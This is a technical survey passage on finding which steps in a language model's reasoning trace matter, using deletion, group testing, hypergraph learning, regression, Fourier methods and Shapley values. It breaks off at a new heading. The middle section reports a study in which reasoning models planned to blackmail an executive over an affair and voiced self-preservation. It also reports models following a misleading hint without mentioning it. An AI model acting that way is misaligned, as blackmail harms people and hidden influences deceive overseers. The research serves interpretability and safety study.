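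Suppose that removing the other cue as well lowers the log-odds by another 1.7, to 1.1, and the probability to 75%. The effects add exactly on the log-odds scale, so there is no interaction on that scale. On the probability scale, each deletion alone lowers the probability by less than five percentage points, but the two together lower it by 24. An auditor with a threshold of ten points would find that the pair tests positive and each cue alone tests negative, even though neither cue replaces the other. Steps with moderate effects can therefore look like substitutes when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

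*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) divides the contributions of a step and the steps before it into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. The paper proves that only the redundant part is above zero for a step that only repeats earlier reasoning. One trace gives too few samples to estimate these quantities, so the method generates variants with the same sequence of steps but different numbers. It can flag repetition, but it doesn't delete the repeated step to see whether the answer depends on it.

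### How often models correct an error

Editing a single step rarely has an effect, which Nikankin and colleagues attribute to redundancy, so substitutes seem to be common in real traces. Corrections are harder to count.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces with correct answers, altered one step, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. They collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small model without special training in reasoning. The answer was wrong in 27.8% of them. The model noticed and corrected the error in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the other 45.3%. The share of wrong answers was 4% on grade-school mathematics, 22% on general-knowledge questions, and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

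The figure for corrections is probably too high. Jia and Mu used another language model to label the continuations, and human annotators judged that in many of those labelled "corrections", the model that wrote them had just ignored the error. Rewording the labelling instructions raised the share of recoveries without a correction from 4% to 89%. The share of wrong answers is much more stable, although on the harder tasks the annotators found fewer errors that spread than the labelling model did.

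This distinction matters for pooling because only a written correction adds a step whose deletion could bring the error back. If the model silently ignores a mistake, the answer stays the same whether or not the auditor deletes the mistake.

Models trained to reason recover more often. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers in 3% to 17% of Jia and Mu's continuations, depending on the task. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave reasoning models a wrong first step and found that accuracy typically fell by 3.7% to 11.4%, though one large model, Qwen3-235B, was unaffected. Both experiments planted the errors, so they measured how models respond to mistakes, not how many corrections an ordinary trace contains. Jia and Mu altered only one step at a time and expect that consistent changes to several steps could spread further.

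### A trace with 128 steps

In a larger example, a trace of 128 steps contains both jointly needed steps and substitutes. The answer needs step 20 and either step 50 or step 100. The auditor deletes steps and forces an answer, and every result is reliable. The answer changes if the auditor deletes step 20 or both steps 50 and 100.

Deleting each step on its own takes 128 tests and finds only step 20. Step 20 isn't enough to produce the answer, even though these tests make it look like the only step that matters.

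Repeated binary splitting also finds step 20, in eight tests, and clears steps 1 to 19 on the way. It then deletes steps 21 to 128 together. The answer changes because steps 50 and 100 are both gone, so the search starts halving those steps. The table compares the rest of this search with that of an otherwise identical version that leaves the cleared steps deleted instead of putting them back.

| Test | Deleted, with cleared steps put back | Answer | Deleted, with cleared steps left out | Answer |
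|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21–128 | Changes | 1–19 and 21–128 | Changes |
| 10 | 21–74 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–74 | Survives |
| 11 | 75–101 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–101 | Changes |
| 12 | 102–115 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–88 | Survives |
| 13 | 116–122 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–95 | Survives |
| 14 | 123–125 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–98 | Survives |
| 15 | 126–127 | Survives | 1–19 and 21–100 | Changes |
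| 16 | – | – | 1–19 and 21–99 | Survives |
| 17 | – | – | All but 20 and 100 | Survives |

The ordinary search goes wrong at test 10. It deletes steps 21 to 74, including step 50, but the answer doesn't change because step 100 is still there. The search therefore clears all of them and puts step 50 back. At test 11 it deletes step 100, and the answer doesn't change because step 50 is there again. Every later test is negative too. The search has already recorded that steps 21 to 128 contain an important step, so after clearing the other 107 it names step 128 without ever testing that step by itself.

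The other version doesn't make this mistake because step 50 is still missing when it deletes step 100. It finds step 100 at test 16, and test 17 confirms that steps 20 and 100 are enough by themselves. It works on the same principle as deleting steps one at a time without putting them back, but uses halving to save tests. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar binary search that includes a fixed set of items in every pool while halving the rest.

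Those 17 tests give one sufficient set, but the auditor doesn't yet know whether there are others. Nine more tests settle that:

- Test 18 deletes step 20 alone. The answer changes, so every sufficient set includes step 20.
- Tests 19 to 24 hold step 100 out and search for a substitute. Test 15 has already shown that the answer changes when the auditor deletes step 100 along with the 98 other steps before it, leaving step 20 in place. Halving those 98 steps leads to step 50 in six tests.
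- Test 25 keeps only steps 20 and 50. The answer survives, so this pair is also sufficient.
- Test 26 deletes only steps 50 and 100. The answer changes, so no third step can replace them.

The auditor has found the full rule in 26 tests. Testing every pair of steps would take 8,128 tests. Even an auditor who knew in advance that the rule involved one indispensable step and one pair of substitutes would need at least 20 tests, because there are 1,024,128 possible rules of that form.

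All of this depends on the test being monotone. If step 30 were an error and step 40 its correction, the search that leaves cleared steps out would delete both early and never identify either. The sufficient set it returned would still be valid, since the model can answer without those two steps. But the auditor wouldn't learn from it that deleting step 40 alone from the original trace changes the answer.

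### Removing content until it stays away

Forced answers stop the model from rewriting what the auditor removes. An auditor who wants to let the model continue needs another way to keep the content out. *Thought Branches*, the study by Macar and colleagues that includes the blackmail scenario, introduces a procedure for this:

1. Resample the trace from the chosen sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text whose meaning is closest to the original.
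3. If the similarity is above the median in the data, move to that sentence and resample again from there.
4. Stop when no sentence in the new text is similar enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

The number of rounds the content survives is its resilience. The stricter measure of importance then uses only rollouts in which the content never comes back:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right].$$

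Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only the replacement sentence Tᵢ to differ in meaning from the original sentence, while the stricter measure requires every sentence Tⱼ from that point on to differ from it.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to four reasoning models. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. They sorted the sentences into categories such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, forming a plan and expressing a wish to survive. The categories scored about the same on the ordinary measure, so it did not identify which kind of sentence led to the blackmail.

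On the stricter measure, planning sentences scored highest, including one that proposed an email to make clear that an executive's affair would come out. Sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. When two outcomes are about equally likely, a divergence of 0.003 means a change of about four percentage points in their probabilities. The self-preservation sentences were also the least resilient, and inserting more of them had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

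The low score for self-preservation is more convincing than the high score for planning. A rollout that never again mentions anything like a threatening email is unlikely to end with one, whatever caused the model to drop the idea. Selecting such rollouts therefore lowers the measured blackmail rate, which may explain part of the planning score. With self-preservation, even the selected rollouts ended much as before. Macar and colleagues still call this a null finding and don't treat it as proof, because a motive could affect the model's internal activity without appearing in the text.

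The same study includes a case where many sentences have small effects that build up. A 14-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The researchers picked 40 questions where the hint raised the share of answers matching it by more than ten percentage points. For each, they chose a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

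The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a sharp rise at any one sentence. An auditor testing single sentences could therefore find nothing, while a pool of 20 might test positive. Splitting that pool wouldn't isolate one responsible sentence, because the effect is spread across the text. When the model had seen the hint, it also used the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less often across the full set of traces.

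The résumé experiment had a similar pattern. Most groups of similar sentences changed the chance of an interview by an average of a percentage point or two. The group with the largest average effect, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", raised it by 7.5 points.

An auditor can't easily pool resilience tests, because the content returns at different places in different rollouts. Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, and they suggest concentrating the resampling on selected positions.

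### Thresholds

Some versions of group testing handle items that don't act independently. In threshold group testing, a pool is positive only if it contains at least t defective items. Ordinary group testing is the case t = 1. If a trace states a necessary result three times and any one statement is enough to preserve the answer, the three sentences fit a threshold of three, because the answer changes only when the auditor deletes them all.

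When the threshold t is two or more, testing items individually is useless because every result is negative. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) describes a simple solution. A tester who already knows t − 1 defective items can add them to every pool, so that one more defective item makes the result positive. Holding step 100 out in every test of the 128-step example works the same way, because step 50 then behaves like an ordinary important step.

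Finding those known items is the hard part, but once the auditor has them, a higher threshold barely increases the number of tests. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026) notes that when the tester can choose each test's threshold, an adaptive search gains little from higher thresholds if a threshold of one is available.

When all pools are fixed in advance, the number of tests still grows in proportion to k log(n/k). van der Hofstad and colleagues show that in a standard random design, group testing with a threshold of two needs about as many tests as ordinary group testing when defective items are very rare, and fewer when they are more common. But they find evidence that threshold testing becomes harder when a fixed share of all items is defective.

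These results assume that every defective item counts equally towards one threshold. The 128-step trace breaks this assumption, because deleting step 20 alone changes the answer but deleting step 50 alone does not. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) describes a more flexible model, complex group testing, which divides the defective items into sets with separate thresholds. Step 20 would form a set with a threshold of one, and steps 50 and 100 would form a set with a threshold of two.

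### Inhibitors

An inhibitor is an item that cancels the effect of a defective one. *Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) gives the example of a chemical that stops the reaction a test relies on. If p is the set of defective items and I the set of inhibitors, the result for a pool G is

$$r(G) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G \cap p \neq \varnothing \text{ and } G \cap I = \varnothing, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

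A reasoning error and its correction fit this pattern when the auditor tests steps by deleting them. The correction acts as the defective item because deleting it alone changes the answer. The error acts as the inhibitor because deleting both steps leaves the answer unchanged.

In this model, the auditor can no longer rule out every step in a pool that tests negative. The number of extra tests depends on how many inhibitors there are. Ganesan, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2014) develop an algorithm in *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* for n items, of which d are defective and r are inhibitors. It needs a number of tests proportional to d log n when there are no more inhibitors than defective items. When inhibitors greatly outnumber defective items, it needs about (r²/d) log n, so doubling the number of inhibitors quadruples the number of tests.

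The basic model assumes that any inhibitor cancels every defective item. This assumption is too strong for a trace, where deleting a miscopied number doesn't cancel the effect of deleting an unrelated formula. *Learning Immune-Defectives Graph through Group Tests* (2015) studies a model that fits traces better, in which each inhibitor cancels only certain defective items and the tester must work out which ones.

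A step can also play both roles, as Ann's and Ben's moves do when each turns the coin. Bui and colleagues call such items hybrid, but leave the exact conditions under which they switch roles to future work.

### Hidden hypergraphs

The most general of these models for monotone tests starts from a list of breaking sets, which are groups of steps that change the answer when deleted together and have no unnecessary members. In the 128-step trace, the breaking sets are {20} and {50, 100}. If each step is a point and each breaking set is an edge joining its points, the list forms a hypergraph, because an edge can join more than two points. The hypergraph is hidden because the auditor sees only whether a pool contains at least one whole edge.

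*Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) shows that this is the same as learning a logical formula without negations. For the example, with xᵢ true when the auditor deletes step i, the formula for a changed answer is

$$x_{20} \lor (x_{50} \land x_{100}).$$

No breaking set may contain another, because tests couldn't detect the larger one. Deleting steps 20 and 77 changes the answer, but so does deleting step 20 alone, so the pair doesn't count as a separate breaking set.

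D'yachkov and colleagues give an adaptive method for at most s breaking sets of at most ℓ steps each. For large n, it needs about

$$s\,\ell \log_2 n$$

tests, which matches the counting bound. Making each set one step larger therefore adds only about s log₂ n tests. With two sets and 128 steps, that is 14 more. Checking combinations directly becomes impossible much sooner, since 128 steps form 8,128 pairs, 341,376 triples and more than ten million sets of four.

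The formula is misleading for traces with many interactions. It treats s and ℓ as fixed while n grows, so it leaves out work that depends only on the number and size of the breaking sets. That work can be very large. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, cite a general lower bound on the order of

$$\left(\frac{2m}{d}\right)^{d/2}$$

tests for m edges of size up to d, which *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) credits to Dana Angluin and Jiang Chen. For 100 edges, and ignoring constant factors, the expression equals 100 for pairs, 2,500 for sets of four and about 37,000 for sets of six.

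The final check in the 128-step example helps explain this growth. To rule out further breaking sets, the auditor has to keep one step from each known set, delete everything else, and confirm that the answer doesn't change. Step 20 has to stay, but the auditor can keep either step 50 or step 100 and has to test both choices, which is why the example needed tests 17 and 25. With ten separate pairs of substitutes, there are 1,024 ways to choose which steps to keep, and an unknown breaking set might show up in only one of them.

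If no step can belong to two breaking sets, one such test is enough, because any other set would lie entirely within the deleted steps. Balkanski and colleagues prove that adaptive methods can learn hypergraphs of this kind using a number of tests proportional to n log⁵ n, however large the edges are. This result concerns very large n. For n = 128 steps, the formula gives about two million tests, using base-2 logarithms and no constant factor.

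Finding interactions takes many more tests when all the pools are chosen in advance. In D'yachkov and colleagues' bounds, the number of tests grows roughly as s^(ℓ+1), so doubling the number of breaking sets multiplies it by about eight for pairs and 16 for triples. Austhof, Reyzin and Tani (2025), in *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries*, report that even for pairs, a method that works for any arrangement of m edges needs at least on the order of m² log n or n² tests, whichever is smaller. They and others need far fewer tests when they assume that the edges are random. Reasoning traces are unlikely to satisfy that assumption, because the structure of the argument determines which steps can substitute for each other.

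In the ten-step trace with two separate calculations, deleting one step from each calculation changes the answer, so steps 1 to 3 and steps 4 to 6 form nine breaking pairs, and each of these steps belongs to three of them. If each calculation had ten steps, there would be 100 breaking pairs. With three such calculations, there would be 1,000 breaking triples but only three minimal sufficient sets, one for each calculation. An auditor can therefore describe the reasoning in such a trace with far fewer sets by looking for steps that preserve the answer than by listing every combination that breaks it.

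## Estimating effects and interactions from many random removals

A yes-or-no test loses information. If deleting a pool of steps lowers the probability of the original answer from 95% to 60%, the model will usually still give that answer, so the pool may test negative. An auditor can keep this information by removing many random sets of steps, recording the probability of the original answer each time, and fitting a formula that predicts that probability from the steps that remain. The formula estimates the effect of every step and can also include interactions between steps. Each measurement takes one pass over the shortened text.

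### Linear regression with few effects

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this method to find which sentences of a document led a model to write a given response. In each trial they keep each sentence with a probability of one half and measure the probability p of the original response. They convert p to log-odds because a sum of effects can run past 0 or 1 on the probability scale. They then fit a linear formula,

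$$\hat{y}(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i,$$

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the estimated effect of keeping that sentence.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) apply the same idea to a model's own reasoning, a task they call thought attribution. The sentences of the trace take the place of the document, and the final response is the text to explain.

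For a trace of 144 steps, the formula has 145 unknowns, so ordinary regression needs at least 145 removals. If few steps matter, far fewer removals are enough. Suppose only step 20 affects the answer. Over 20 random removals, the score is high only in the trials where step 20 is present. Any other step has about a one-in-a-million chance of being present in exactly those trials, so the scores almost certainly identify step 20. When several steps matter, their effects add together and the auditor needs more removals. As in group testing, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps.

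Regression can use this sparsity through an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the error that the fit has to minimise:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{j}\left(y_j - \hat{y}(v_j)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

A weight stays at exactly zero unless it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. A larger λ leaves fewer steps with a non-zero weight. Statisticians call this method the LASSO. In one example from *ContextCite*, 32 removals were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

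Sentences in a reference document are often fairly independent, so their effects may add up more often than those of reasoning steps. In the ten-step trace with two separate calculations, the effects don't add up. If each step is kept half the time, and a removal scores 1 when the answer stays the same and 0 when it changes, the best linear formula gives each of the six calculation steps a weight of about 0.22 and each comment a weight of zero. Deleting single steps detected none of these six substitutes, but the formula detects all of them because most random removals have already broken the other calculation.

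But this formula explains only 40% of the variation in the outcome. Its weights would also be the same if steps 1, 2 and 4 formed one calculation and steps 3, 5 and 6 the other, so the auditor can't tell which steps belong together.

### Terms for pairs

A formula can represent interactions between two steps if it has a term for each pair:

$$\hat{y}(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, v_i v_j.$$

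Two steps, A and B, are substitutes if, for example, the original answer has a probability of 90% when either is present and 10% when both are missing. That probability is exactly 0.1 + 0.8v_A + 0.8v_B − 0.8v_A v_B. The negative pair term cancels the second 0.8 when both steps are present. If the answer needs both steps, the probability is 0.1 + 0.8v_A v_B.

A trace of 144 steps has 10,296 pairs, so adding a term for each pair raises the number of unknowns about 72-fold, from 145 to 10,441. An L1 penalty makes estimating them more feasible, because the number of removals a sparse fit needs depends mostly on the logarithm of the number of unknowns, which less than doubles.

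Larger sets of steps are harder to handle because fitting an ordinary regression requires listing every candidate term first. The same trace already has 487,344 sets of three steps.

### AttriCoT

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keeps the formula linear but applies it to every step as well as the answer. It divides the question into units x₁, …, x_S and the model's output into units y₁, …, y_T. For each output unit, it models the log probability of the text that the model actually wrote:

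$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t.$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if it is missing, and u_t is the error. In practice, AttriCoT averages the log probability over the tokens in the unit so that long units don't count for more.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and uses a single forward pass to get the new log probability of every later unit. A trace with 144 steps therefore takes 145 passes, including one over the original text, to estimate the effect of each step on every later one. These 10,296 effects, one for each pair of steps, aren't interactions. The weight β_{τ,t} measures how much one step affects the wording of another, not how the two combine to affect the answer.

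The method includes an optional L1 penalty, which is set to zero in the experiments. With one unit missing at a time and no penalty, the regression reduces to subtraction, so β_{τ,t} is the original log probability of unit t minus its log probability without unit τ. The default version is therefore single-step deletion with a graded result, and it can miss substitutes for the same reason that ordinary single-step deletion does.

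To compare methods, the researchers rank the earlier units by their estimated effect on a later one. They remove the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and measure how far the log probability of the later unit falls. The score is the area under the resulting curve, averaged over the output. They mainly compare against a version of the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* that uses the same number of passes.

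The table gives the range across four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro is a set of questions from 14 subjects, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

| Dataset | AttriCoT's score relative to *Thought Anchors* | Change from adding pair removals |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% to 19% higher | +0.6% to +0.9% |
| MATH-500 | 10% to 17% higher | −0.1% to +0.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 9% to 16% higher | +0.4% to +0.8% |
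| GPQA-Diamond | 12% to 21% higher | +0.3% to +1.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 0.2% lower to 4% higher | +0.1% to +0.3% |

AttriCoT scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Part of this advantage probably comes from the test, which measures the same changes in the log probability of the written text that AttriCoT estimates. The score also averages over every unit in the output, so it is a poor measure of how well either method finds the steps behind the final answer. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much worse. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 41% to 131% higher than the best prompt for each model.

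The last column compares the default with a version that uses twice as many passes and removes random pairs in the second half of them. This probably helps so little for two reasons. First, with 144 units, it samples only 144 of the 10,296 pairs, so it has a 1.4% chance of removing any particular pair of substitutes together. Second, even if it does, the linear formula has no interaction term and predicts the effect of removing both units as the sum of their separate effects. The fit can only shift the two weights or leave the difference as error. The researchers list the linear formula's limited expressiveness among the method's limitations.

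### The Fourier expansion

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, looks for interactions without listing every possible set. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, start from the fact that any score that depends on which steps are present has an exact expansion into one coefficient per set of steps. Let f(S) be the score when the auditor keeps the set S. The coefficient of a set T is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|} f(S),$$

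and adding the coefficients back up with the same signs recovers the score:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|} F(T).$$

Two steps have four subsets, so four measurements give all four coefficients. For the substitutes above, the score is 0.1 with neither step and 0.9 with A, B or both. The pair coefficient is (0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = −0.2. The table compares this case with two others that use the same probabilities of 90% and 10%.

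| Coefficient | Substitutes | Needed jointly | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps (the average score) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| First step | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second step | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both steps | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The coefficients distinguish all three cases. Under the sign convention, a negative single-step coefficient means that keeping the step makes the original answer more likely on average. The error has a positive coefficient because keeping it makes that answer less likely on average.

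A trace of 144 steps has 2¹⁴⁴ coefficients, so SPEX depends on two further assumptions. The first is sparsity, which means that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. The second is low degree, which means that the large coefficients each involve few steps. For film reviews of 128 to 255 words, the formulas SPEX fitted had about 114 non-zero coefficients on average.

### How SPEX decodes its measurements

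SPEX chooses all its removals in advance, in a way that makes the large coefficients easy to separate:

1. It generates a structured batch of 2^b removals, such as 256 when b is 8. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins, and each bin contains the sum of the coefficients that fall into it. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
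2. It repeats the batch after switching certain steps from present to missing or the reverse in every removal. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the switched steps. The pattern of sign changes across many such repeats identifies the set.
3. Once it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX can identify that one next.

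Switching one step at a time would take 144 repeats to identify a set. SPEX instead chooses its switches using an error-correcting code, much as Kautz and Singleton did for pools, and needs only about 40 repeats. The code also lets it recover the right set when a few signs are wrong. SPEX uses three independent batches, each of which also has an unswitched version, so with b = 8 it measures 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 removals for 144 steps. With b = 4, the total is 1,968, but each batch has only 16 bins.

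Kang and colleagues measured the formula's accuracy by R², the share of variation in the model's output across new random removals that the formula predicts. They used b = 8 for these results.

| Task | Parts removed | Parts per input | R² for SPEX | R² for the best linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Words | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, questions about several articles | Sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
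| DROP, arithmetic questions about a passage | Words | 128–255 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

HotpotQA is the closest of these to a reasoning trace, because answering a question means combining sentences from different articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But on this task, SPEX left more than a third of the variation unexplained after tens of thousands of removals.

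### Using small interactions to find larger ones

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of removals by also assuming that large interactions rarely appear alone. If a set of three inputs has a large coefficient, some of the pairs and single inputs within it usually do too. To check this, they took the sets with the largest coefficients in each of 20 samples from two tasks and dropped one input from each set. On average, the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

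ProxySPEX measures the effects of random removals and fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the ones before it. A tree might first split the removals by whether step A is present, then split each group by whether step B is present. It can therefore capture A's own effect first, then its interaction with B. ProxySPEX converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps only the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

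Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n removals. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many, and its formulas were about 15% to 25% more accurate than the LASSO's. The table applies these settings to an average trace of 144 steps and 4,208 tokens, on the assumption that each SPEX or ProxySPEX removal deletes half the text.

| Method | Forward passes | Tokens read | Interactions it can represent |
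|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 144 | 0.6 million | None |
| AttriCoT with pair removals | 288 | 1.2 million | None |
| ProxySPEX | 2,065–8,260 | 4–17 million | Mainly those built on smaller effects |
| SPEX | 1,968–31,488 | 4–66 million | Sets of up to about five steps |

The assumption holds for substitutes and jointly needed steps, whose single-step coefficients are as large as their pair coefficient. It fails for the coin story in which Ann and Ben each turn the coin. Suppose the original answer is 90% likely when both turns or neither are present, and 10% likely when only one is. The pair coefficient is then 0.4 and both single-step coefficients are zero, so splitting a tree on either step alone doesn't improve its predictions. Butler and colleagues' boosted trees performed poorly in simulations with sparse five-input interactions and no smaller effects. SPEX works without the smaller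 effects but requires far more removals.

AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) reviews the use of both methods on input features, training data and model components. For example, Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to find groups of attention heads that a model could lose with little effect on its accuracy. No published study appears to have used either method on the steps of a reasoning trace, so it isn't known whether the effects in a trace are sparse and low-degree enough for these methods to work. A calculation that needs ten steps together would be difficult for them, because its largest interaction involves all ten.

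### Shapley values

An auditor may want one number per step instead of a list of interactions. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a joint effect among the steps that produce it. The auditor starts with an empty trace, adds the steps back one at a time in a random order, and records how much the score v changes when step i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

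$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in S come before step i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among language models that work together, lists four conditions that no other rule satisfies:

- The shares add up to the total effect.
- Interchangeable members get equal shares.
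- A member that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- When two games are combined, each member's shares add up.

In the 128-step trace, the answer needs step 20 and either step 50 or step 100. If the score is 1 when the answer survives and 0 when it doesn't, step 20 gets a value of 2/3, steps 50 and 100 get 1/6 each, and the other 125 steps get zero. The values identify all three steps and rank the indispensable one highest. In the ten-step trace, each of the six calculation steps gets 1/6.

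Shapley values don't reveal how the steps combine, though. Two substitutes with a joint effect of 0.8 get 0.4 each, and so do two jointly needed steps. The reason is visible in the Fourier coefficients, which determine the Shapley values:

$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T|\ \text{odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The formula omits sets with an even number of steps, including all pairs. The sign of the pair coefficient distinguishes the two cases. An auditor who has already run SPEX or ProxySPEX can use this formula to get approximate Shapley values without further tests.

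Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the trace, or 2¹⁴⁴ subsets for 144 steps, so researchers usually average over a sample of random orders. In the 128-step trace, reducing the standard error for step 50 to 0.03 takes about 154 orders. Each order adds back 128 steps, for a total of nearly 20,000 tests, even if every test is perfectly reliable. *SalaMAnder* (2025) uses a sparse approximation to reduce the number of tests when calculating Shapley values for the components of chains of thought in mathematics.

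### Dividing the blame for a failed agent run

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's program for finding the step that made an agent fail, also estimates Shapley values, which lets it handle failures that need two mistakes. Correcting either mistake would prevent such a failure, so re-drawing one step makes that step look fully responsible if the other mistake is still in place, but almost irrelevant if the other step has already been re-drawn. Shapley values average over both cases and give each step half the blame.

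To test a set of steps, the program keeps the original actions at those steps, lets the agent choose again at all the others instead of deleting them, and measures how often the run still fails. Unlike ordinary resampling, this method can resample scattered steps. But an original action may no longer make sense after the agent has made a different choice earlier.

Shah samples random orders in pairs, each with its reverse, to reduce noise. The program also runs new rollouts whenever a set of steps comes up again. Reusing the earlier result would save computation, but it would hide the variation between estimates and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

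In an artificial test with three steps, the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The total effect to divide among the steps is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so each of the two should get 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for the third step. The estimator therefore works on a simple case with a known answer, but Shah reports no such test on a real agent.

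The total number of rollouts is the number of steps times the number of orders times the number of rollouts per set. A ten-step run with 100 orders and 20 rollouts per set would take about 20,000 partial or full reruns of the agent. Shah therefore lets the user limit the computation and runs this analysis only on request.

### Whether the broken text still describes the reasoning

All these methods assume that the model treats a shortened trace as the same reasoning with some information missing. If the auditor removes half of 144 steps at random, only about 36 of the 143 pairs of neighbouring steps remain intact. Much of the remaining text will refer to quantities and plans that were removed.

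*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) illustrates the problem with "This movie is great", which becomes ungrammatical without "is". *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how removing or blanking out parts of an input can skew a model's predictions even when the relevant information remains. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes the same objection to Shapley values, because they depend on how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. A step in a trace could therefore get a large weight because removing it disrupts the model's predictions, even though the answer never depended on the step's content.

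Even if the model handled gaps well, random removals would still measure a step's average effect in heavily damaged traces, which may differ from its effect in the original. In the ten-step trace, the linear formula gives step 1 a weight of 0.22, yet deleting only step 1 from the full trace changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the weight reflects what step 1 does when the other calculation is usually broken. The weight is therefore evidence that the step could support the answer, but not that the model relied on it.

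Heavy removal can also make the results uninformative. The core sets that Nikankin and colleagues found contained at least 18% of the steps on average, or 26 of 144. If an answer needs 26 particular steps, removing half the trace at random keeps them all about once in 67 million attempts. The log probability may still vary among the failures, but those differences are between texts from which the model can't reach the answer.

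Lighter removals avoid much of this but rarely show interactions. The auditor can remove only three or four steps at once if all 26 steps are to remain about half the time. If each removal takes out four steps, it includes a given pair about once in 1,700 times, compared with once in four when it takes out half the trace. With a few thousand passes, the auditor therefore can't study all pairs under conditions close to the original trace and has to choose which to test.

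Replacing steps with plausible new ones, instead of removing them, would keep the text natural. Nikankin and colleagues chose removal partly because an auditor can easily remove many steps at once, while writing consistent replacements requires a capable model.

Even a high R² shows only that the formula predicts results on other damaged texts of the same kind well. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) accordingly treats deletion as a way to find which written steps preserve the prediction when the model reads them as context, and doesn't claim that deletion reveals the computation inside the model.

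## Choosing what to test first from cheap signals

An auditor who can't test every step, let alone every pair of steps, can choose where to start using signals that take much less computation than rollouts. Some come from inside the network, such as the few attention heads described in *Thought Anchors* that concentrate on particular sentences. Others come from the text, such as another model's predictions of which steps are important. These signals provide only guesses about which steps matter, but they can reduce the number of tests a search needs.

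### Building pools from guesses

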